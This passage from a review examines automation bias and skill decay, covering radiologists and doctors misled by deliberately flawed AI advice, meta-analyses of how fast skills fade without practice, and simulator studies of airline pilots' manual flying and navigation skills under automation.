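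A strong bias appeared after ten correct suggestions, but those suggestions may not have caused it. Every radiologist saw the same ten first, so there was no comparison group that saw a wrong suggestion on the first mammogram. The radiologists may have already believed that AI reads mammograms well. Their average reading time also fell over the session, perhaps because they were checking less or because they had got used to the software.

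*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to hospitals, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product that made many errors. This could distort the result in either direction. Frequent errors give alert readers more chances to become suspicious, but a real system's rarer errors might be easier to spot if they looked stranger.

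### Where radiologists look when the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues; full paper in *Radiology*, July 2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

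When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, down from 71% when they had read the same cases unaided. The cancers they missed were omission errors. The readers also looked at fewer places, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second compared with 0.47 before. The fixation rate fell by only about 6%, whereas detection fell by almost half. Unless most of the missing fixations would have landed on the tumours, readers must also have looked at some tumours and dismissed or failed to recognise them.

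Readers raised fewer false alarms when they saw the AI mark something harmless. They correctly cleared 39% of these healthy cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. With AI, then, they reported fewer cancers as well as fewer harmless findings. In signal detection theory, this looks partly like a higher criterion, meaning more reluctance to report anything. The AI gave its marks suspicion scores, some as low as 10 out of 100, so a low score may itself have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious there without AI, but only two did with it.

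All the readers first worked without AI, and none read the cases twice without it. Some of the change could therefore come from seeing the cases again, although six weeks is long enough to forget most of them.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Relying on the AI's marks saves effort when the marks are in the right place, but makes it easier to miss a cancer the AI didn't mark.

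Radiologists can also correct many of the AI's mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after either an AI or another radiologist had read the mammogram. The AI alone was right in 74.0% of cases and the first radiologists in 84.5%. After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8% when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had, so the gap narrowed from 10.5 percentage points to 4.2.

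Screening with AI can find more cancers overall, even if radiologists miss some they would have caught alone. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, describes a large randomized trial in Sweden's MASAI project, in which AI-supported screening found 244 cancers and standard double reading found 203. Radiologists in the AI group looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks.

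### Heatmaps and other explanations

An explanation could reduce automation bias by giving people something to check the advice against. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (*European Radiology*, 2026) tested this with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

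When ordinary AI advice was shown first, the radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases. Heatmaps reduced this to 17.8%. The two least experienced radiologists followed the altered rating in 25 of 60 decisions (41.7%) without heatmaps and 12 (20.0%) with them. For the two most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one case in six.

Heatmaps may have helped less than these figures suggest. Everyone saw them in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice. The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to catch. They changed the AI's rating, but if they kept the heatmap from the original reading, it could have contradicted the new rating. An AI that really misreads an image would produce a heatmap that matches its mistake. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that heatmaps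 show where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation probably helps only when it lets the user see the particular mistake.

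Pesapane also recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before opening the AI's output, calling this the easiest protection available. The heatmap study gives this advice little support. Radiologists who rated an image before seeing the AI's rating still moved towards its wrong rating in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as when they saw the AI's rating first (36.1%). They had already examined the image, so they must have changed their minds because they gave the AI's rating more weight than their own, not because they had failed to look.

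### Doctors advised by language models

Language models can present wrong advice in fluent, confident prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting them was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors did.

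Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. This average covers all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the other three were unaffected, the difference in the flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how well these doctors would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that included a no-advice baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below it.

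Warnings tied to particular cases seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating that three other language models gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of them may just have followed the traffic light, which would work only if the other models didn't make the same mistake.

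In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before they saw the advice. Forty-six doctors answered 16 dermatology questions each. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

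In 48 of these decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may have persuaded doctors to change their answers. Alternatively, doctors whom the model had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously, although they had been instructed to rate the sources separately from the answer.

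### Longer exposure

Few studies have measured whether automation bias grows as people use an aid for longer. The mammography experiments can't show this, because Dratsch and colleagues gave everyone the same ten correct suggestions first, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers in the eye-tracking study had little experience of AI. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial on that study in which Abbasi and Giess call for research into how people's interactions with AI change in everyday use.

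The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tracked people's trust and bias over time. Seeing the aid fail affected both more than a run of reliable help did. In the earlier experiments with the space capsule, people who had never seen the aid fail were also less likely to check its diagnoses. Bias might therefore grow while an aid seems to work and shrink after people notice a failure.

Radiologists may not notice wrong advice for years, because a missed cancer can stay hidden until the next screening or until the patient has symptoms. Taib and colleagues relied on three years of follow-up to establish the right answer in some cases. The radiologist Paola Clauser, whom Hall quotes, worries that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system could overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Her prediction is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

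Researchers could test directly whether exposure strengthens automation bias by randomly assigning radiologists to see ten, 100 or 500 correct suggestions before the first wrong one. If it does, those who had seen 500 should accept the wrong suggestion most often. The researchers would also have to give some radiologists the same number of cases without AI, to allow for fatigue and practice.

### Bias without skill loss

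A radiologist who misses a cancer while using AI might still find it without AI. The 39% in the eye-tracking study measures how the readers performed with AI, and nobody tested them again without it. They had detected 71% of the same cancers six weeks earlier and had little experience with AI, so a sudden loss of skill is unlikely to explain the result.

Chanda and colleagues provide even clearer evidence, because the doctors in their study who gave up a correct answer had written it down unaided moments before. They could evidently answer the question, but changed their minds when they saw the advice.

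People can also show automation bias without having trouble when they return to unaided work. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids for the space capsule: one that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the actions to take, and one that carried them out after the participant agreed. All three led to automation bias, but only the most automated one caused problems when people went back to working by hand.

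Losing skill may make people more likely to accept wrong automated advice. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, perhaps because they were less confident in their own reading or less able to see what was wrong. An experienced radiologist whose skill faded might become easier to mislead for the same reasons. So if a radiologist accepts more wrong advice after a year with AI, the cause could be lost skill or greater trust in the system.

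## How fast skills fade when they are not used at all

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how quickly people lose skills when they stop using them altogether. This is the simplest case of skill loss, and understanding it helps us judge whether a year of working with AI could have made a radiologist less skilled.

For their 1998 review, Arthur and colleagues excluded 11 of their 189 results as outliers. They sorted the remaining 178, from 8,719 people, by how long people had gone without practice. Tatel later redid the analysis for motor skills alone, using only studies from 1998 or earlier to keep the comparison fair. Motor skills end in a physical action, such as steering or putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe, rather than a spoken or written answer.

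The table shows the average change since the end of training, in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. The motor column covers accuracy scores only.

| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Motor skills (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.02 (3) | in the row below |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
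| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The range of *d* in Arthur and colleagues' abstract, −0.01 to −1.4, doesn't quite match their table. A *d* of −1.4 means that the average person's later score would fall below about 92% of the scores at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues write instead that after more than a year the average person was performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound milder than it is.

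The rows draw on different studies, so neither column tracks one skill over time. In the middle column, people who had been away for one to three months had lost less than people who had been away for a week. A longer break doesn't restore a skill, so the studies in the two rows must have differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used. Results also varied widely within a row. In the 1-to-7-day row of the middle column, they ranged from a loss of 5.24 standard deviations to a gain of 0.82.

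### How soon the loss begins

The two analyses differ most on the first week, the period most relevant to the claim that skills start to fade early. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of about one standard deviation, while Tatel found losses of 0.13 for motor accuracy and 0.12 for motor speed.

The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Several studies in the 1998 review had people memorise nonsense syllables, which have no meaning to aid recall, and Tatel's rules excluded such studies. Arthur and colleagues had already found in their own data that, across all gaps in practice, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones.

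Tests of motor skills may also understate the loss. Someone steering a moving target sees every mistake at once and can start relearning during the first attempt, so the score for that attempt includes some of the recovery. Someone who has forgotten a list of syllables gets no such help from the test.

Some people were probably also still learning. In 378 of the 1,352 results in Tatel's full collection, people performed better after the gap than before it, and 256 of those results came from gaps of a week or less. For people who hadn't finished learning, the retention test may have been another practice session. An average of −0.13 can therefore combine people who were getting worse with people who were still improving. It is good evidence that motor skills don't usually collapse within a week, but weaker evidence that they don't decline at all.

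In the motor column, performance appears to drop sharply in the second week, to −0.75, and the loss then stays about the same until the third month. But the second-week figure comes from only nine results and 174 people, so it is weak evidence of when the loss begins.

These findings do not establish how quickly professional knowledge fades at first. Much of the work that people hand to automation is cognitive, such as calculating, recalling procedures and diagnosing faults. The larger first-week figure also comes from a cognitive task, but that task was remembering nonsense syllables, which are a poor stand-in for what a doctor knows about pneumonia because the doctor's knowledge connects to much else that the doctor knows and uses.

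### A loss of 0.08 a month

In the main analysis, Tatel fitted a line through all the results from studies up to October 2022. People lost 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 on measures of speed and on scores that mixed speed with accuracy. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the article Tatel and Phillip Ackerman published from this work, draws on 457 reports and gives the same monthly rates as the dissertation.

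For accuracy, the formula in the dissertation is

$$d = -0.25 - 0.08m$$

where *m* is the number of months without regular practice. After six months, for example, it gives −0.25 − 0.48, or −0.73. Tatel's own predictions, in the table below, differ slightly because they use the unrounded monthly rate. The last column comes from the published article.

| Measure | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Half the gain from training lost |
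|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.48 | −0.72 | −1.18 | about 6.5 months |
| Speed | −0.33 | −0.52 | −0.90 | about 13 months |
| Speed and accuracy mixed | −0.77 | −0.96 | −1.33 | about 11 months |

Accuracy takes 9 to 12 months to fall by one standard deviation, which is a large loss. If everyone in a newly trained class lost that much, a student who graduated at the 50th percentile would fall to the level of someone at the 16th percentile on graduation day. A student at the 90th percentile, who starts 1.28 standard deviations above the average, would fall to the 61st. In practice, students would probably lose different amounts.

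The last column of the table compares the loss with what people gained from training. Training had improved accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. A loss of 0.72 after six months leaves 0.77, or about 52% of the gain. Training had improved speed more, by 1.89 standard deviations, and people also lost speed more slowly, so they took about twice as long to lose half of that gain. Tatel advises some caution here, because the studies that measured speed used different tasks from those that measured accuracy, and some tasks leave more room to improve than others.

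The formula is a rough guide at best for a particular skill, because the time since training explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results and 5% in the speed results. Tatel suspects that the losses are underestimates, because many researchers reported one average score for a whole retention test, including attempts made after people had begun to relearn. Unpublished studies showed somewhat larger losses in accuracy than published ones (0.53 against 0.35), perhaps because a training study is easier to publish if people keep what they learned.

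### The missing quarter of a standard deviation

According to the formula, people are already 0.25 standard deviations worse at month zero, which is as much as they would lose over the next three months. Forgetting takes time, so the −0.25 must reflect something else that happens between the last attempt in training and the first attempt at the retest, however soon the retest comes.

A straight line through all the results may start below zero because people forget quickly for a few days and slowly afterwards. If so, the early loss is real and supports the idea that skills begin to fade sooner than people expect.

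But testing can produce the same pattern without any forgetting. Wherever the data allowed, Tatel compared people's performance at the end of training, when they had warmed up, with their first attempt on return. Trainers also often stop once a person reaches a set standard. Somebody who reaches it on a lucky attempt will tend to do a little worse the next time, even ten minutes later.

The estimate of early loss also depends on the choice of data. At one week the formula predicts −0.27, about twice the loss that Tatel found for motor accuracy in the older studies. Tatel calculated the effect size differently for another 39 accuracy results, because the original researchers had reported only the statistics from comparing each person's two scores. In that set, the loss at month zero was 0.07, and the confidence interval (−0.28 to 0.15) included zero. The monthly rate was 0.07, close to the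 0.08 in the main analysis, although with so few results it too could have been zero. The month-zero figure, which is the one needed to judge how soon the loss begins, is therefore less dependable than the monthly rate.

### Whether the decline speeds up

If people lost a skill slowly at first and then faster and faster, the results should curve downwards as the gap lengthens. Tatel tried both curves and straight lines, and the curves fitted no better for speed or mixed scores. A curve fitted better for accuracy, but it implied that people improved at some point as their time without practice grew, which makes no sense for a skill that nobody is using. The pooled results therefore show no sign that the loss accelerates.

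However, they aren't a strong test of this. The main analysis used 493 gaps, of which 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. Tatel left out the two longest, of five and ten years, because they would have had too much influence on the line.

An average can also seem to decline steadily when none of the skills in it does. Suppose each of twelve skills holds steady until it drops by a full standard deviation in a single week, one skill in January, another in February and so on. Their average would decline almost evenly over the year.

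The line also can't continue indefinitely. At 24 months, it predicts a loss in accuracy of 2.12 standard deviations, when training had added only 1.49. That would leave people worse than they were before training, which is hard to believe, especially as early researchers such as Swift found that people could relearn an old skill faster than they had first learned it. At some point the decline presumably levels off, or the few studies with very long gaps happened to use skills that people lose unusually fast.

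### Novices in a simulated cockpit

Following one skill over several gaps in practice shows the shape of the decline better. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) did this in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, with 38 people at Delft University of Technology. Nearly all were students, and none had done the task before. Using a sidestick, they had to keep a simulated airliner about the size of a Boeing 757 at the correct pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilted left or right). The aircraft was flying close to a stall, where it tends to drift by itself.

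Each person did 100 runs of 90 seconds, spread over four days, and saw their score after every run. The researchers then formed three groups with similar training results. One group returned for testing only after six months, another after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six months. The tests before six months had only five runs each, to limit how much people relearned from them.

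Wijlens and colleagues concluded that people lose this skill quickly at first and then more slowly. At each group's first retest, people were significantly worse than at the end of training. The average error had risen by 0.19 degrees in pitch, from about 1.3 degrees, and by 0.58 degrees in roll, from about 1.8 degrees. But the groups that had been away for two, three and six months did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers had expected little loss at first and a faster loss later, because two earlier experiments, on simulated space flight and on flying helicopters, had found that pattern.

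This conclusion is tentative because each group had only 12 or 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between two months and six. The earliest retest was also about 58 days after training, so the loss could have come in the first week or the seventh. Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, reached the same conclusion about the curve by applying mathematical models of how people steer to data from the same 38 people. Wijlens and colleagues call for at least twice as many people per group and for gaps ranging from hours to several years.

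People kept most of what they had learned, despite a real early drop. Their average errors at the start of training were about 5 degrees in pitch and a little over 6 in roll. By the first retest, they had lost roughly 5% of their improvement in pitch and 13% in roll. The larger loss in roll fits with how they had learned, since their pitch control levelled off early in training and they went on practising it for longer after mastering it.

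The averages again hid large differences between people. Of the 13 people who stayed away for the full six months, three performed within the normal range for the end of training from their first run back, in both pitch and roll. But one person in the group tested at three months got worse at controlling roll during the final test, despite 25 runs of practice.

People probably didn't get worse because they tried less hard, since they moved the stick significantly more at their first retest than at the end of training. Wijlens and colleagues suggest that participants were keen to do well after a long break. The extra movement also resembles the overshooting and correcting that Bainbridge expected from experienced operators whose manual skill had faded.

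### How quickly the skill came back

To compare relearning with learning, Wijlens and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors in each phase:

$$\text{error on run } i = p_a + (1-F)^i\,(p_0 - p_a)$$

Here *p*₀ is the error at the start, *p*ₐ is the error at which the person stops improving, and *F* is the share of the remaining gap between them that the person closes on each run. In the group that stayed away for six months, *F* for pitch was 0.065 during training and 0.226 at the retest, which means people needed about ten runs to halve the gap during training and fewer than three at the retest. They relearned roll more slowly than pitch, halving the gap about every ten runs, but this was still faster than during training, when it took 15.

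The group that returned at three and six months also relearned faster than it had first learned. The group that returned every two months didn't, but it had little left to relearn at six months. The curve for that group's pitch errors was approaching a value below zero, which is impossible, so the rate taken from the curve means very little.

Being able to recover a lost skill quickly helps less in jobs where the first attempt matters. Tatel contrasts riding a bicycle after many years, when a person wobbles and then rides smoothly, with giving CPR, when the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Taking over from failed automation is often more like giving CPR. A pilot who needs three practice approaches to become competent again may have to land on the first approach.

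### What changes the rate

Tatel looked for features of tasks and studies that went with a faster or slower decline, and found the clearest difference between laboratory tasks and real ones. People lost accuracy more slowly on real tasks than on laboratory tasks, with a difference of 0.11 standard deviations a month. That difference is larger than the average loss of 0.08, so the average must combine skills that fade at very different rates. Medical, military and sporting skills all lasted better than laboratory tasks, with no clear difference among them. This may be because people care more about keeping a skill they expect to need.

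People also tended to retain complex skills better than simple ones. Tatel suggests that difficult tasks take more attention and effort to learn, which helps people remember them. But the real tasks were also more complex than the laboratory ones, so it isn't clear whether realism or complexity made the difference.

Occasional practice seemed to help. In studies where people had a few chances to use the skill during the gap, such as an earlier test or a hospital placement, they lost accuracy more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month. Mixed scores showed a similar pattern that could have been due to chance, and speed showed almost no difference. This compares separate studies, which may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that practice slowed the loss or show how often people would need it.

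The Delft experiment gives only modest support. The people who returned every two months were not significantly worse at six months than at the end of training, while the other two groups were. But the three groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, and the group with one extra test did worse on average than the group with none. Five runs were enough to restore people's accuracy after two months away, but not after three.

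Researchers have long thought that the amount of original practice matters most, especially practice that continues after a person can do the task. Arthur and colleagues could hardly test this, because 83% of their results included no information about such practice. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an older experiment in which 465 students learned to keep a pointer on a target. Some practised for one hour and others for eight, and they were retested between one day and two years later. More practice led to better performance overall, but after two years the eight-hour group was no better than the one-hour group. Eight hours is very little compared with a career, so this doesn't show that experts lose their advantage in the same way.

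Reviewers disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences, such as the checks before a flight, faster than continuous control, such as steering. Most earlier reviewers thought so. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with a loss of 0.71 for sequences and 1.04 for continuous tasks, which in their review included problem solving. Tatel found that sequences faded faster on mixed scores but not on accuracy. The distinction may predict so little because many real jobs combine the two. A surgeon, for example, follows set steps while constantly adjusting to changes in the patient's body.

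Some apparent differences in how fast skills fade probably have nothing to do with skill. Accuracy fell faster when researchers told people to be quick than when they told them to be accurate. The instructions are unlikely to have made people forget faster, so people were probably trading speed for accuracy differently after the period without practice. In the studies that measured both speed and accuracy, losses in the two were only weakly correlated (0.16).

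### From disuse to supervision

People who supervise automation differ from the people in these studies in two important ways. Most participants had only just learned the skill, while a radiologist or an airline captain may have used theirs for decades. Supervisors also don't stop using the skill completely, because they still watch the task and do parts of it.

Watching automation do a task may protect a person's skill, but only if they go through the task in their head as they watch. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the gap, because they regarded rehearsal as practice. They cite evidence that mental rehearsal helps more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. A pilot who follows the autopilot's approach and thinks about what to do next may therefore keep more of the planning skill than of the feel for the controls.

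This suggests that supervisors should lose their skills more slowly than people who stop altogether, but automation can also cause problems that simple disuse doesn't, such as the poor monitoring that outlasted the automation in the gauge experiment. Rates of forgetting can't predict such effects, but they give a rough standard for comparison. For a pilot who hasn't flown for four months, the accuracy formula predicts a loss of a little over half a standard deviation, though the formula is based mainly on people who had practiced far less.

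## Which flying skills pilots lose while supervising automation

After four months without flying, people forget procedures more than they lose the skill of controlling the aircraft. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other. After the break, the groups had forgotten enough of the procedures to matter in practice, but their control of the aircraft had worsened only in some respects and never by enough to matter.

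Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, use this experiment to separate two kinds of flying skill. Hand-eye skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include recalling procedures, tracking the remaining steps, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is wrong. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Casner compares hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bike, which people tend to keep once they learn them well. Arthur and colleagues likewise found smaller losses on physical tasks than on cognitive ones.

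Airline pilots rarely go four months without flying. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had averaged 623 hours in the previous year, but automation had done much of the flying, and each system had removed a different kind of practice. The flight director calculates how the pilot should move the controls to follow the planned route and displays this as a cue. A pilot who follows the cue by hand still moves the controls, but no longer has to work out each movement by scanning separate instruments for height, speed and direction. The autopilot moves the controls for the pilot, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed.

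The flight management computer does most of the navigating. Before departure, the crew enters the route as a series of points, with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg as the aircraft passes each point. Without it, pilots have to tune in radio beacons, set a course to each one and reset the equipment along the way. An alerting system monitors for instrument failures and recommends responses to many of them, so pilots get less practice diagnosing faults.

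Pilots could keep their cognitive skills while supervising these systems, because airlines expect them to check the computer's work. For example, when the computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should make a rough calculation too. Many airlines also let pilots switch the automation off now and then for practice. Casner and colleagues therefore expected hand-eye skills to last, but cognitive skills to last only in pilots who kept following what the computer was doing.

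### Controlling the aircraft by hand

The 16 pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 for U.S. airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a 747-400 simulator, they flew into an airport that most of them didn't know. They flew the arrival in three ways: with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand from the basic instruments, setting the engine thrust themselves. They flew only by hand during the approach and the missed approach, which is the climb pilots make when they can't land. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

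The table counts speed errors of more than 10 knots, altitude errors of more than 300 feet, and deviations from the flight path large enough to move the indicator to the end of its scale.

| Task | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
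| Approach: left or right of path | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: above or below path | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were mostly intact, though somewhat rusty. The few pilots who strayed from the approach path quickly noticed and broke off the approach. The clear exception is speed during the missed approach, where pilots made many more errors without the flight director. The odds of an error were nine times as high:

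$$\frac{12/20}{2/30} = 9$$

The article's text reverses the two conditions, but its table shows more errors without the flight director. The extra errors don't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because a missed approach is busy even for a pilot in good practice and nobody had tested these pilots before they began working with automation. Pilots who practised more did no better, but only two of the 16 ever practised without the flight director, so the comparison could hardly have detected a benefit.

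A larger study also found a weakness in speed control. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator straight after their annual licence check. They had to fly an approach on one engine, without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then climb away because cloud hid the runway. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) published the work as a journal article, *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*.

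Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily. After allowing for total flying hours, the correlation between hand-flown approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the remaining differences between pilots. Ebbatson examined more than 70 measures of performance, so a few were bound to correlate with practice by chance, but chance would produce a correlation this strong only about once in a thousand tests. Total flying hours predicted none of the measures. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in less automated aircraft moved the controls differently, but they kept to their path and speed no more accurately.

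The number of approaches a pilot flew by hand last month may reflect a habit of many years, since a pilot who flew ten probably flew several the month before as well. The result therefore doesn't establish that speed control fades within a month. Pilots also have some choice about when to switch the automation off, and those who fly well by hand may switch it off more often. However, the test may have understated the loss, because all the pilots had just passed a check and spent two days in the simulator, which gave them time to warm up.

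Long-haul pilots make a useful comparison because their schedules limit their practice regardless of their preferences. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from the same European airline. They chose nearly all the pilots at random because volunteers might be unusually good. In the previous 30 days, the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. The researchers disabled the simulator's autopilot, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand, without the flight director.

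Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a *p* value of about 0.07). But the captains' typical deviation from the path was more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically, which is much stronger evidence that the captains flew less accurately.

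The comparison is weaker evidence that lack of practice was the reason. The captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. In their last two simulator sessions, the captains had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand.

For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and the type of route predicted performance better than anything else, including rank. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school, so age is less likely to explain the difference. However, short-haul crews also fly with automation, so the long-haul pilots may have been less accurate because they had too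 few chances to land. That would make them worse at landing even if they flew the rest of the journey by hand.

These results are compatible with the finding that hand-eye skills were mostly intact, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while the other researchers measured small deviations. A pilot can lose some precision and still land safely. Nine of the 57 pilots broke the licence limit, but that limit is stricter than the end of the indicator's scale, so some of them might have passed the test that the 747 pilots took.

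### Keeping track of the flight

The 747 pilots had more trouble when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate with radio beacons. All 16 had trained extensively in this method, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots or attempts with an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
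| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Locate the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot flew the sequence without these errors. Seven pilots misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway has to stop trying to land. Four had not set the final approach course printed on their chart and passed two nautical miles or more to the east of the point. The other three announced it at least three miles too early or too late.

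The pilots could still work the equipment. Of the 16, 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 found their way to it. They went wrong mainly when they had to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude they had read on the chart and said aloud.

Such errors could come from lapsed attention as well as lost skill. The flight computer normally moves on to the next leg by itself, so a pilot who relies on it may stop thinking about what comes next. Casner and colleagues could have tried to distinguish these causes by warning the pilots that they would have to keep track of the legs themselves, then repeating the test.

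The number of errors also doesn't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because no one had tested them earlier. Suppose four of the 16 would have misplaced the missed approach point even when they navigated by beacon every day. Automation could then account for only three of the seven errors. The pilots were also working at an unfamiliar airport with a copilot who would not point out mistakes, so even well-practised pilots would probably have made some.

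A sample of 16 pilots is enough to show that some experienced pilots struggle without the flight computer, but it gives only a rough idea of how many. If seven of 16 make an error, the rate among similar pilots could plausibly be from about 20% to 70%. John Hansman, an aviation researcher at MIT whom Inside Science consulted, considered the sample size reasonable because realistic simulator experiments are expensive.

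Researchers had also found signs of decline before airliners had flight computers. Seltzer and McBrayer (1971), in *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill*, tested 70 private and commercial pilots who had held their licences for six months to nine years. Their instrument flying apparently got worse with time. Automation is therefore only one possible reason why a pilot gets worse at navigating.

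In *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues tested 24 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were still flying regularly, eight had been away from their aircraft for six to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Including the current pilots helps to show which problems come from time away. Collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed to suffer most, while planning, prediction and communication held up better.

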